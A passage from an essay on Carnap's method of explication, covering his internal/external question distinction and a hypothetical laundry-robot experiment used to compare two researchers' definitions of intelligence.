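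Morreau's objection is probably strongest for simplicity and weaker for fruitfulness, because future research could put the definitions in almost any order. It also doesn't remove an existing cycle. If A, B and C have the rankings in the example, the people choosing between them still need scores, grades or some other way to decide.

### A practical question

Carnap probably would not have minded that his criteria leave something to decide. In his essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, also from 1950, he distinguished questions asked within a linguistic framework from questions about whether to use the framework. "Is there a prime number greater than 100?" is an internal question, which people can answer using arithmetic. "Should we talk about numbers at all?" is an external question, which he considered a practical one about what the framework would help people do.

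De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, follows Howard Stein in applying this distinction to explication. Only the explicatum belongs to an exact framework, so whether it is a good replacement for the explicandum is an external question, which people have to answer in light of their goals.

A practical choice need not be arbitrary. Carnap thought that people choosing a framework should consider how efficient, fruitful and simple it would be, and that these were questions of fact. Whether a definition of deception helps predict which answers will cost users money is also a question of fact, even if people disagree about whether to use the definition.

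Wang and Chen could settle more of their disagreement this way. Chen suggests testing intelligence in simulated worlds, such as one where a robot does the laundry. Researchers would control the weather and the accuracy of the forecast, ask the robot when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and measure how wet the clothes are at the end.

To separate the two definitions, they could change the climate halfway through, so that morning clouds are followed by sunshine instead of rain. Suppose a robot with a fixed rule gets the clothes dry on 48 of the first 50 days and 10 of the last 50, for a total of 58. A robot that starts without a rule and learns from its mistakes gets them dry on 22 and then 32, for a total of 54. Wang would say that the fixed-rule robot has no intelligence, because it never adapts. The fixed-rule robot benefited more from its predictions overall, although Chen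 might rate it lower for never updating them.

Both researchers could accept these numbers and still disagree about which robot is more intelligent. A buyer would have an easier choice. They would want the robot with the fixed rule if they expected the old climate to last, and the robot that learns if they expected the climate to keep changing.
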